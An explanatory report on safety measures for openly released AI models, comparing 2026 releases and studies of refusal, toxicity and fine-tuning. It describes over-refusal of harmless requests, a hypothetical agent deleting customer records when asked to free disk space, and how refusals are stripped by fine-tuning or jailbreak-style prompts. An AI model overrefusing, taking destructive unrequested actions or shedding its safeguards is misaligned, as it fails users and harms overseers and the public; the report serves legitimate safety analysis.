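# Should openly released AI models come with built-in safety behaviour? Accidental misuse, deliberate misuse and the type of harm

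## What is an open base model, and where can safety be built in?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine what the model produces from a given input. Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek have all published open-weight models. Businesses, researchers and hobbyists run them on their own machines, without going through the developer. The developer may have trained the model to decline harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone who downloads the model can change that behaviour. People therefore disagree about which safeguards a developer should build in, against which harms and for whose protection.

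An "open-weight" model is less open than an "open source" one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. People who download a model can inspect its weights, but they usually have to rely on the developer's account of what went into it.

### Base models and chat models

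Developers first pretrain a language model on text, from which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. NVIDIA (2026) pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, science and machine-written text. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. For example, the sample prompt for the base version on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page is "Once upon a time,". A base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it does not reliably answer questions and has not been trained to refuse them.

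Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples. NVIDIA's examples covered instruction following, tool use, code and science. The company then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. This produces a chat model, which follows instructions. If the developer wants the model to decline certain requests, it adds refusal training, which uses examples or rewards to teach the model to do so.

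People outside the laboratories, and some inside them, use "base model" much more loosely, for any released model that others build on. When Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, published its first open-weight model, the software developer Simon Willison called it a "strong base model for fine-tuning" in *Inkling* (2026), although the company had already trained it to hold conversations. Mistral's *Leanstral* page, which records the legal status of the company's models, classes Mistral Small 4 as a "Base Model". Yet Small 4 combines Mistral's instruction-following, reasoning and coding lines, according to *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, vLLM's guide to running it. Elsewhere Mistral uses the term strictly, describing the base version of Mistral Large 3 as "not fine-tuned for instruction or reasoning tasks".

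A rule that "base models must refuse dangerous requests" is workable if "base models" means released models in general. If it means base models in the strict sense, the rule requires a behaviour that developers normally add at the next stage, and a developer who complied would be publishing something closer to a chat model. From here on, this report uses "base model" only in the strict sense and "open-weight model" for any model released for download, whether base or chat.

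### Where a developer can add safety

The earliest way to build in safety is data filtering, in which the developer removes harmful material before training so that the model never learns from it. Google DeepMind reports that it filtered Gemma 4's data for child sexual abuse material at several stages and also removed certain personal information. Because filtering changes what the model knows, it affects both the base and chat versions, and users can't switch it off. Anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to supply it. Sorting trillions of tokens correctly is difficult because the harm in a passage often depends on its context. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may discover a poor filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

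Safety-minded pretraining works on the text that remains. A developer can rewrite a hateful passage as a discussion of why it is hateful, label harmful passages so that the model learns to tell them apart, or add examples of good conduct. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra offers at most a related example. Its pretraining corpus includes about 340 million tokens of synthetic text based on collections of moral stories and social norms, less than 0.002% of the total, but NVIDIA gives accuracy as its reason for including "alignment style data". Safety-minded pretraining aims to change the model's tendencies, and this change too would travel with the weights and reach the base model. Acting early is attractive, Casper and colleagues explain, because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. But in their reading of the research so far,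 curating data to influence tendencies such as toxicity or refusal has not produced durable safeguards.

Refusal training comes after pretraining. It changes how the model responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Every copy of the chat version includes this training, but malicious users can weaken it with further fine-tuning, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that well-meaning users can damage a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open release.

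Refusal training also varies in quality between developers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives results for nine models, six of them open-weight. All nine scored 98% or higher on StrongREJECT, a test made up of plainly harmful requests. FORTRESS is harder because its harmful requests were written to get past a model's safeguards. Scores on those requests ranged from 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 96.0% for Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. FORTRESS also contains harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and a high score on these means that the model helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 98.5% on them, while Claude Fable 5 scored only 55.1% because it refused so many. Filters around the closed model may contribute to both of its scores. There is a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, but some models handle it much better than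 others. Inkling, for example, scored 78.0% on the harmful requests and 95.9% on the harmless ones.

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs or outputs, which can then be blocked. One recent example is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), a small model built on one of Google's. It takes in a user's prompt and, optionally, an image, the main model's response and a safety policy that the operator has written. It then labels the prompt and the response. A guard model does not change the main model. Its weights may be just as open, but they are a separate download, and it protects only where someone has installed it and acts on its labels.

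The last layer is the product built on the model. A downstream developer (a person or firm that builds on a model someone else released) decides who may use the service, what standing instructions the model receives, how many requests a user can make and when a human steps in. Thinking Machines Lab advises these developers to add content filtering, rate limits and monitoring, and not to use Inkling for medical or legal decisions without further fine-tuning, testing and human oversight. These safeguards are not part of the released weights, so each firm has to build them again, and a person who runs the model at home has none of them.

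### Inside the model, around it, and procedures

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, offered a broader classification in August 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* divides the available measures into three groups:

- model-based safeguards, which sit in the weights and which users cannot easily separate from the model. They include training data curation and fine-tuning that resists tampering, as well as watermarks in the weights, which help investigators trace a model but do not stop anyone from using it;
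- scaffolding-based safeguards, which the developer releases alongside the model, such as content filters and marks that identify AI-generated output;
- procedures, such as audits, documentation, release in stages, checks on who the customers are, withdrawal of a model and the decision not to publish it.

Data filtering, safety-minded pretraining and refusal training build safety into the model itself. Guard models and the filters in a finished product are scaffolding around it. The institute's researchers accept that users can "trivially" disable scaffolding, but still recommend it because it protects against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and because downstream developers can build it into their products.

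They single out two measures as especially important: training data curation and full-access audits, in which testers may alter the model as well as question it, as the public will be able to do. Thinking Machines Lab did something similar before it released Inkling. It fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks, and found no new advantage over open-weight models already in circulation. From such an audit, the developer learns how much depends on the model's protection, which is arguably the more useful thing to know before an irreversible decision. The audit itself adds no protection.

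### One question, three systems

Suppose someone wants to know how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The usual maximum for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours. The question is ordinary, but it involves a danger, because an overdose can destroy the liver.

A base model continues the question as if it were the opening of a document. If the wording resembles a patient leaflet, the continuation may well contain the correct dose. It may also be four more questions, because such questions often appear in lists, or an imitation of a forum reply that gives a wrong dose. Data filtering does little to help here, because no sensible filter would remove medical advice about a common painkiller.

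A chat model is far more likely to give the figure. A good one adds that other medicines may contain the same ingredient and that some people need a lower limit. A badly tuned one refuses because the question resembles one about self-poisoning, and the person then looks for the answer in a less careful source.

A guard model placed in front labels the question safe and lets it through, then does the same for the answer. Most users would notice no difference. The guard model is useful when the same question follows a message about wanting to die. If the developer passes the earlier message to the guard model, the product can show a crisis line instead of a dosage. A policy written by the operator also helps, since a pharmacy would want to allow dosage questions that a homework app for children might block. But a strict policy can cause over-refusal, as refusal training can.

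### Four releases of 2026

The table compares four open-weight releases, mostly using their developers' own documentation. The percentages are Thinking Machines Lab's results on the harmful requests in FORTRESS. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) page gives that model's release date, and DeepSeek lists base weights for download in the V4 family.

| Release | Base weights published? | Chat version trained to refuse? | Guard model supplied? | Data filtering disclosed? |
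|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Yes, in the V4 family | Refuses in tests, weakly under pressure (36.0%) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June), NVIDIA | Yes | Refuses in tests (77.6%) | As a separate download | Yes, chiefly for quality, licences and political slant |
| Inkling (July), Thinking Machines Lab | Apparently not | Yes (78.0%) | No; the company suggests Meta's Llama Guard | In general terms only |
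| Gemma 4 31B, Google DeepMind | Yes | Few policy violations in the developer's tests | Not with the model | Yes, including abuse material and personal data |

The evidence for the entry on Inkling's base weights is indirect. A user on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, asked the company to publish them. Google has its own guard model, but its *ShieldGemma model card* refers readers to Gemma 3, the previous generation. For Gemma 4, Google encourages developers to choose their own safeguards. NVIDIA also used a small classifier, fine-tuned on its content-safety data, to screen machine-written training text, though it describes the purpose as quality.

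The first column matters because, if base weights are available, a person who wants a model without refusals can start from the version that never had them and teach it to follow instructions. This takes skill and computing power, but suitable training examples are not hard to find. NVIDIA, for example, has published large parts of its own fine-tuning data. Refusal training in such a release protects the people who choose the chat version, who are probably the great majority.

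### No recall, no central monitoring

Developers of closed models also rely on refusal training and filters, and users get around those too. Two things set an open release apart.

The first is that the developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and removed the old one from its page, but existing copies would have kept working. The UK AI Security Institute still considers both steps worthwhile because they slow the spread of the faulty version.

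The second is that no one can monitor its use centrally. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Thinking Machines Lab can do this for the copy of Inkling that it hosts, but not for copies that people have downloaded. A licence can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms, and cite reports of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit ban. The lack of monitoring also affects users who mean no harm. If a hosted model starts giving out wrong doses, the company may see the pattern in its records and correct it within days. When the same model runs on thousands of private machines, the developer learns of the problem only if somebody reports it.

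## Why does it matter whether misuse is accidental or deliberate?

A safeguard in an open-weight model works only while the person running the model leaves it in place, so its effectiveness depends largely on what that person wants. Accidental misuse causes harm that the user or downstream developer did not seek, as when a parent gives a child too much medicine because a chatbot got the dose wrong. The parent has no reason to remove a safeguard that would have caught the mistake. Deliberate misuse is use by someone who wants the harmful result, which gives them a reason to remove the safeguard. With an open-weight model, they can work on removing it in private for as long as they like.

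The same goes for repairs. If a developer finds a fault and publishes a corrected model, a pharmacy that relies on it will probably update. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that malicious users have an incentive not to update.

This difference in motive is one reason why the UK AI Security Institute recommends add-on safeguards even though they "can be trivially disabled", and differences in skill are another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that many users will lack "the skill or incentive" to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Removal takes both, so the parent, who has no incentive, will leave them in place, as will a wrongdoer without the skill.

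### Accidents, misuse and structure

The distinction is older than today's chatbots. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, wrote that the field usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

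Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse left out what they called structural risks. The division focuses on which person or system went wrong at the last step before the harm. Structural risks come from the incentives that everyone faces, so they would stay much the same even if any one person behaved better. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Open release has a structural side too, since a developer that trains its model to refuse harmful requests may change little if several rivals publish similar models that don't.

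Current guidance for open-weight models still separates misuse from accidents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) does so, and was written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer. Its misuse risks include the ease of removing safety features, the developer's inability to see what people do with the model, and the loss of reliable labels on AI-made content. Its two accident risks are narrower than the everyday word suggests. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, and a flaw in one popular model can spread to all the products built on it. Both affect downstream developers first, and would reach the parent with the wrong dose only as a customer of one of those developers.

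### Four kinds of actor

Tse and colleagues also rank the people who might use a frontier open-weight model by what they are able to do with it:

- ordinary users, who do not modify weights and rely on published tricks and ready-made tools;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune or edit a model on a single server using public software;
- professional teams, who have the engineering capacity for full fine-tuning and for building agents around the model;
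- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data, money and computing power are comparable to a model developer's.

The ranking measures ability, not motive. Most professional teams mean no harm, and some ordinary users do. The ranking is useful mainly because the groups affect each other. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish the result, which ordinary users can then download without any skill. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The largest open-weight models are partly protected by their size. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and expertise. Small models that run on a laptop don't have this protection.

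Ranking attackers by skill alone can mislead. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six separate attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A good programmer may easily remove a model's refusals but not know how to use its answers about biology, while a trained biologist may understand the answers but be unable to remove the refusals until somebody publishes a copy without them. Zhang criticises developers for often leaving their assumptions about the attacker unstated. A finding that a model "adds little risk" could be right for a lone beginner with a weekend to spare but wrong for a funded group with a year.

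### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much the mix of people matters. If every incident does the same amount of harm, then:

**share of harm prevented = sum over groups of (share of incidents × share the safeguard stops)**

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of accidents, 50% of deliberate misuse by unskilled people and no deliberate misuse by skilled people. It is applied to two types of harm, each with 1,000 incidents. In the first, 900 incidents are accidents, 90 are unskilled misuse and 10 are skilled misuse. The safeguard prevents 810 accidents and 45 cases of unskilled misuse, or 85.5% of the total. In the second, 10 incidents are accidents, 90 are unskilled misuse and 900 are skilled misuse. The same safeguard prevents 9 accidents and 45 cases of unskilled misuse, or 5.4% of the total.

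Then someone publishes a copy of the model with the safeguard already removed. Unskilled people no longer have to remove it themselves, so suppose the safeguard now stops only 5% of them.

| Accidents / unskilled / skilled | Harm prevented before stripped copies | Harm prevented after |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 90 / 10 | 85.5% | about 81.5% |
| 10 / 90 / 900 | 5.4% | about 1.4% |

The stripped copy has little effect on prevention of the first harm, but it removes about three quarters of the safeguard's small benefit against the second. If the safeguard stopped 99% of accidents instead of 90%, prevention would rise by 8.1 percentage points for the first harm and by less than a tenth of a point for the second.

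Equal harm per incident is the least realistic assumption. Skilled people can usually do more damage than others, and with some weapons vastly more. Suppose that in the first mix each skilled incident does 100 times the damage of any other. The ten skilled incidents then do more damage than the other 990 combined, and the share of harm prevented falls from 85.5% to about 43%. If each does 1,000 times the damage, the share falls below 8%. The safeguard still prevents the same 855 incidents and helps the people it protects just as much. But a developer who is worried about total harm has to look beyond refusals and consider what the model knows, or whether to release it at all.

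Real figures are hard to get because nobody monitors private copies of a model. The formula is still useful for understanding why one person may call a refusal worthwhile while another says it is only for show. They may agree on how easily people can remove it but have different harms in mind.

### Hard cases

Intent is often mixed or missing, and some common situations don't fit either category.

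*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) classes models that assist suicide attempts as an accident risk, alongside bad health advice. A person in crisis who asks a chatbot about ways to harm themselves is seeking the harmful result, as in deliberate misuse, but the model that helps them is behaving in a way that nobody intended. This classification seems right for choosing safeguards. Someone in that state may be undecided and is unlikely to begin by retraining a model, so a response that declines to give methods and points to help has a chance of reaching them. Over-refusal can take away this protection. The person may already have a copy with the safety behaviour removed, perhaps installed months earlier because the original kept refusing harmless questions.

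An impulsive user wants to hurt someone, but may not want to for long. For example, a man might try to make a humiliating fake picture of his former partner an hour after a break-up. His misuse is deliberate, but a refusal may stop him if getting round it would take an evening's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, even though determined ones will find another copy. The man in this example belongs to the group for whom the invented figure fell from 50% to 5%, so an easily found stripped model makes the most difference to people like him.

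The careless downstream developer is harder to classify, because they remove a safeguard without intending harm. A firm might fine-tune a model on its customer-service records, unknowingly weaken its refusals, and release it to the public. Another might turn off a guard model because it slows the product down. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar decision behind the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators established that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

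"Accident" may be too kind a word for harm caused by a firm's carelessness. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Blame matters for the law. In safeguard design, carelessness calls for measures between those for accidents and those for misuse: refusals that survive ordinary fine-tuning, even if they would not survive an attack, and clear instructions to test the model again after fine-tuning.

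The last case is an agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself, causing damage that nobody asked for. For example, it might delete a company's customer records when asked to free up disk space. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse, where the user has bad intent, from misalignment, where the AI system does, and from mistakes, where there is no adversary. According to the paper, standard safety engineering, such as testing, should drastically reduce mistakes. Refusal training does little here because the request was harmless. Backups, limited permissions and a confirmation step before any deletion would help much more. Most of these safeguards belong in the product, and the operator has good reason to keep them there, though a developer can also train the model to check before it does something irreversible.

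Intent is therefore a rough guide to whether a built-in safeguard will prevent misuse. It is better to consider whether the person who controls the model would want the safeguard gone, and whether they could remove it or find a copy without it.

### Marginal risk

The formula hides another difficulty. A refusal prevents harm only if the person could not easily have got the same help elsewhere. When a web search gives the answer in a minute, a model could refuse every request on the topic and prevent almost nothing. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method for assessing it in six steps:

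1. Name the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm or get past those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the risk.

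In their two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the new models as well, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. Image-editing software had long made the fake images possible, but a fine-tuned open model let people without any skill make them of a specific person on an ordinary laptop.

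Such judgements go out of date. The one about software flaws was made in February 2024 and rested on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically. Zhang reports that by 2026 Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from public release because of cybersecurity concerns, and that early polling of experts suggested the balance might favour attackers in the short term.

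A more basic objection is that small increments add up. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that every new release raises the level of some harm by 2% over the release before. Each increase looks minor, but after twenty releases the harm is 49% higher. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and argues that companies or regulators need to set a tolerable level of risk first, then measure each addition against it. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* says that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%, and that a company whose increase is too large to be approved can split it into two smaller ones. The post acknowledges that simple addition can overstate the danger, because developers use similar technology and some of the harms overlap.

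The risk a developer reports depends on the baseline. In the example, a developer that compares its model with the latest rival will report 2% every time, while one that compares it with the world before modern AI would report 49% by the twentieth release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes the stricter approach of first estimating each step of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then working out what the models add. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* calls the comparison for open releases a "moving target". It describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba followed one developer's release within weeks with models of similar capability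 and no comparable evaluations.

Despite this objection, marginal risk is still the right measure of what one safeguard or one release changes. It does not show whether the total risk is acceptable, and Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not a complete basis for deciding on a release. The total can also fall. Better defences outside the model, such as stronger computer security, can keep the added risk low even as models improve.

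Williams and colleagues examined the safety policies of thirteen organisations in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to the risk of their own models relative to competitors'. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed the company to relax a safeguard if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without a comparable safeguard, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. For deliberate misuse, this reasoning holds if wrongdoers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions hold in practice. Their method covers only intentional misuse, and the reasoning works less well for accidents.

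The argument that safeguards are pointless when a rival model has none fails for accidental misuse, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. A parent with a sick child uses whichever model is already on their phone rather than searching for the least careful one. If the developer of a popular model drops its safeguards because an obscure rival has none, everyone who uses the popular model loses protection, while determined wrongdoers may gain very little.

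## How far do built-in safeguards protect people who mean no harm?

People who mean no harm usually leave a model's safeguards in place, so their protection depends on how well those safeguards work. Chat training greatly reduces toxic language in reply to ordinary requests. It does less for someone in a crisis, who needs a good answer more than a refusal. A downstream developer can also accidentally weaken a model's safety by training it on harmless data.

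### Toxic and biased output

Base models produce toxic output, such as insults, slurs, threats and sexual remarks, because their training text contains some. An early test, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences, sampled 25 continuations of each and recorded how often at least one was toxic.

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven open-weight models, including the base and chat versions of two. They used one set of harmless prompts and one set of toxic prompts, and scored the replies for toxicity with Google's Perspective API.

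| Model | Harmless prompts, base | Harmless prompts, chat | Toxic prompts, base | Toxic prompts, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 2.6% | 98.8% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 4.7% | 99.5% | 79.3% |

Meta's chat training cut the toxicity of Llama 3.1 8B by 87% on harmless prompts but by only 36% on toxic ones, so people who were not looking for abuse gained the most. The figures are rough because Zhang and colleagues describe their measure both as an average score and as a sign of how often toxic replies occur. Both models are old by 2026 standards.

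A developer who looks only at a model's overall toxicity rate can miss an increase on one topic. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, ran 2,400 prompts through several small open-weight models. The chat version of Llama 2 7B gave toxic replies to 6.3% of them, down from 9.2% for the base version. But on the 100 prompts about gender, the number of toxic replies rose from 7 to 15, although this is a small sample.

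### Why data filtering works poorly for toxicity

Data filtering is better suited to keeping specialist knowledge out of a model than to stopping it from learning abuse, because an insult requires only ordinary words and a hostile attitude. Casper and colleagues doubt that filtering for toxicity gives durable protection, and see more promise in filtering out an entire field of science or engineering.

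Filtering also has side effects. A model needs examples of abuse to recognise it, so removing them can make the model less useful for moderation. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites research in which toxicity filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text and at general tasks. Filters also make mistakes with informal speech and discussions of identity, and the survey cites other work in which filtering marginalised dialects and mentions of minority groups.

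Meta gave similar reasons for leaving Llama 2's pretraining data largely unfiltered. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company excluded some sites with a lot of personal information but did no other filtering. It wanted the model to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups. It also expected the chat version to need fewer safety training examples as a result. Meta's classifier rated about 0.2% of the pretraining documents as probably toxic.

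This choice had a drawback for anyone who used the base model. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about different groups, the largest Llama 2 base model gave toxic output 24.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the largest Llama 1 model. Meta suspected that the light filtering explained why Llama 2 did no better than its rivals. It warned developers to deploy the models only after significant safety tuning, so the protection depended on developers following that advice.

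Two studies from 2025 support Meta's doubts about filtering but point to different remedies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abuse. With 10% of the data from 4chan, the base model's toxicity score on ToxiGen rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. Weak steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, lowered that model's score to 16.3 and the score of the model trained only on clean text to 36.3. Further training on preferred answers also worked better on the model trained with 4chan data, which then scored 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean-text model.

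Li and colleagues attribute this to how models represent ideas. A model trained on little abusive text may mix its representation of toxicity with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity also damages other abilities. More examples make the representation clearer and easier to suppress. The advantage shrank once more than 10% of the data came from 4chan, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

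In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed harmful text before their model learned from it. They scored web pages for risk and rewrote moderately harmful ones as explanations, such as a parent telling a child about the history of lynching. They turned the worst pages into moral lessons and into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also inserted warning tags into harmful passages. After each version of their 1.7-billion-parameter model had received the usual instruction and safety training, they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

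| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full recipe, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model with no exposure to harmful material does not learn how to respond to it.

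Both teams therefore think filtering is not enough, but they disagree about what the model should learn from. Li and colleagues leave some abusive text unaltered in the training data and rely on later training or steering to suppress abusive output. Maini and colleagues argue that later training only hides what a model has learned, so the developer should change the data before training on it.

The disagreement matters most when a developer publishes the base model. Li and colleagues' approach makes that version more toxic, and whoever runs the model has to apply the steering. The base model from Maini and colleagues complied with 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for a standard one. Maini and colleagues' approach seems better for preventing accidents, because it protects people who take no safety measures themselves. Neither study settles this for current models, which are hundreds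 of times larger. The two teams also measured different things: Li's measured toxic language, and Maini's measured compliance with harmful requests.

Later work supports adding good examples over removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers inserted synthetic examples into the ordinary training mix. This improved the model's behaviour, complemented later training and barely affected general abilities. They saw no obvious need to filter the rest of the data for this purpose.

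### How harmless fine-tuning weakens safety

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first clear evidence that harmless fine-tuning could damage safety. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used collections of ordinary instructions. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of replies rated 5.

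After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A second dataset, Dolly, had a similar but smaller effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. The damage also varied by subject, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the weaker categories, so a developer who tests only for abusive language could miss it.

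One likely reason is that safety training changes a model less deeply than it appears to. Maini and colleagues cite research suggesting that it mainly affects the first few words of a reply. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples in which the assistant helps immediately may make the model more likely to open by complying again, even if none of the examples is harmful.

Hawkins and colleagues found the same problem with toxicity. They fine-tuned chat models on the Dolly dataset's 15,000 examples of question answering, summarising and other ordinary tasks, using a method that changes only a small part of the model. The table shows the share of their 2,400 prompts that produced toxic replies.

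| Model | Base | Chat | Chat after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

In three of the four cases, the fine-tuned model was about as toxic as the base model or worse. Llama 2 changed little, though its chat version had the highest rate before fine-tuning. The same researchers tested popular variants published by others and found toxicity hard to predict from a variant's purpose. An "uncensored" Llama 2 7B gave toxic replies to 10% of prompts. A copy of Gemma 2 2B altered to remove refusals stayed at 0.8%, close to the original's rate. Refusing requests and avoiding abusive language are evidently separate behaviours, so a developer needs to test both.

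Further training on harmless material can still undo a model's safety training. In the 2025 experiment by Maini and colleagues, every version of the model looked safe after safety training, with compliance with harmful requests close to zero. Further training on school mathematics raised the standard version's compliance to 38.8%. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade safety. It also explains that the problem is hard to prevent because tools that screen training data for toxic content have nothing to detect. Tse and colleagues warn that current arrangements do not adequately address these risks.

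The open models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger ones may keep their safeguards better or worse after fine-tuning. Even so, a downstream developer cannot assume that a fine-tuned model still matches the safety scores on the original model card.

### People at risk of suicide

A person who mentions suicidal thoughts is often asking for support, and a refusal can leave them without it. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight chat models, six of them open-weight, more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. They used another AI model to judge whether each reply engaged with the person and whether it showed any of 29 warning signs, such as ignoring the distress, giving inaccurate information or agreeing uncritically with harmful beliefs.

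Depending on the dataset, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of posts, and Llama 3.1 8B with 9.5% to 18.9%. Most of the other models almost always engaged. But a reply could engage with a post and still be unsafe. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, between 17.8% and 63.9% of replies had at least one warning sign.

Goel and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling the models which suicide-related themes a post contained made them refuse less, but on the Reddit posts it made four of the eight models riskier. The share of replies with a warning sign rose from 51.7% to 64.4% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. A response protocol that clinicians had helped to write worked much better. It told the models how to acknowledge distress, check immediate safety and direct people to support. With the protocol and the themes together, only 1.9% to 3.3% of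 replies to the Reddit posts had a warning sign, and the protocol alone produced most of the improvement.

A downstream developer can put such a protocol in the model's standing instructions without retraining the model. The company that publishes the weights could also supply one, though people who run the model directly would have to install it themselves. These results come from single posts and an automated judge, so they do not show whether such a protocol would help anyone in practice.

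Suppressing refusals inside two open models raised the share of risky replies to a sample of Reddit posts from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The sample contained an unusually high share of posts that each model had refused, but the finding is still a concern for anyone who turns to a model whose refusals have been suppressed in a crisis.

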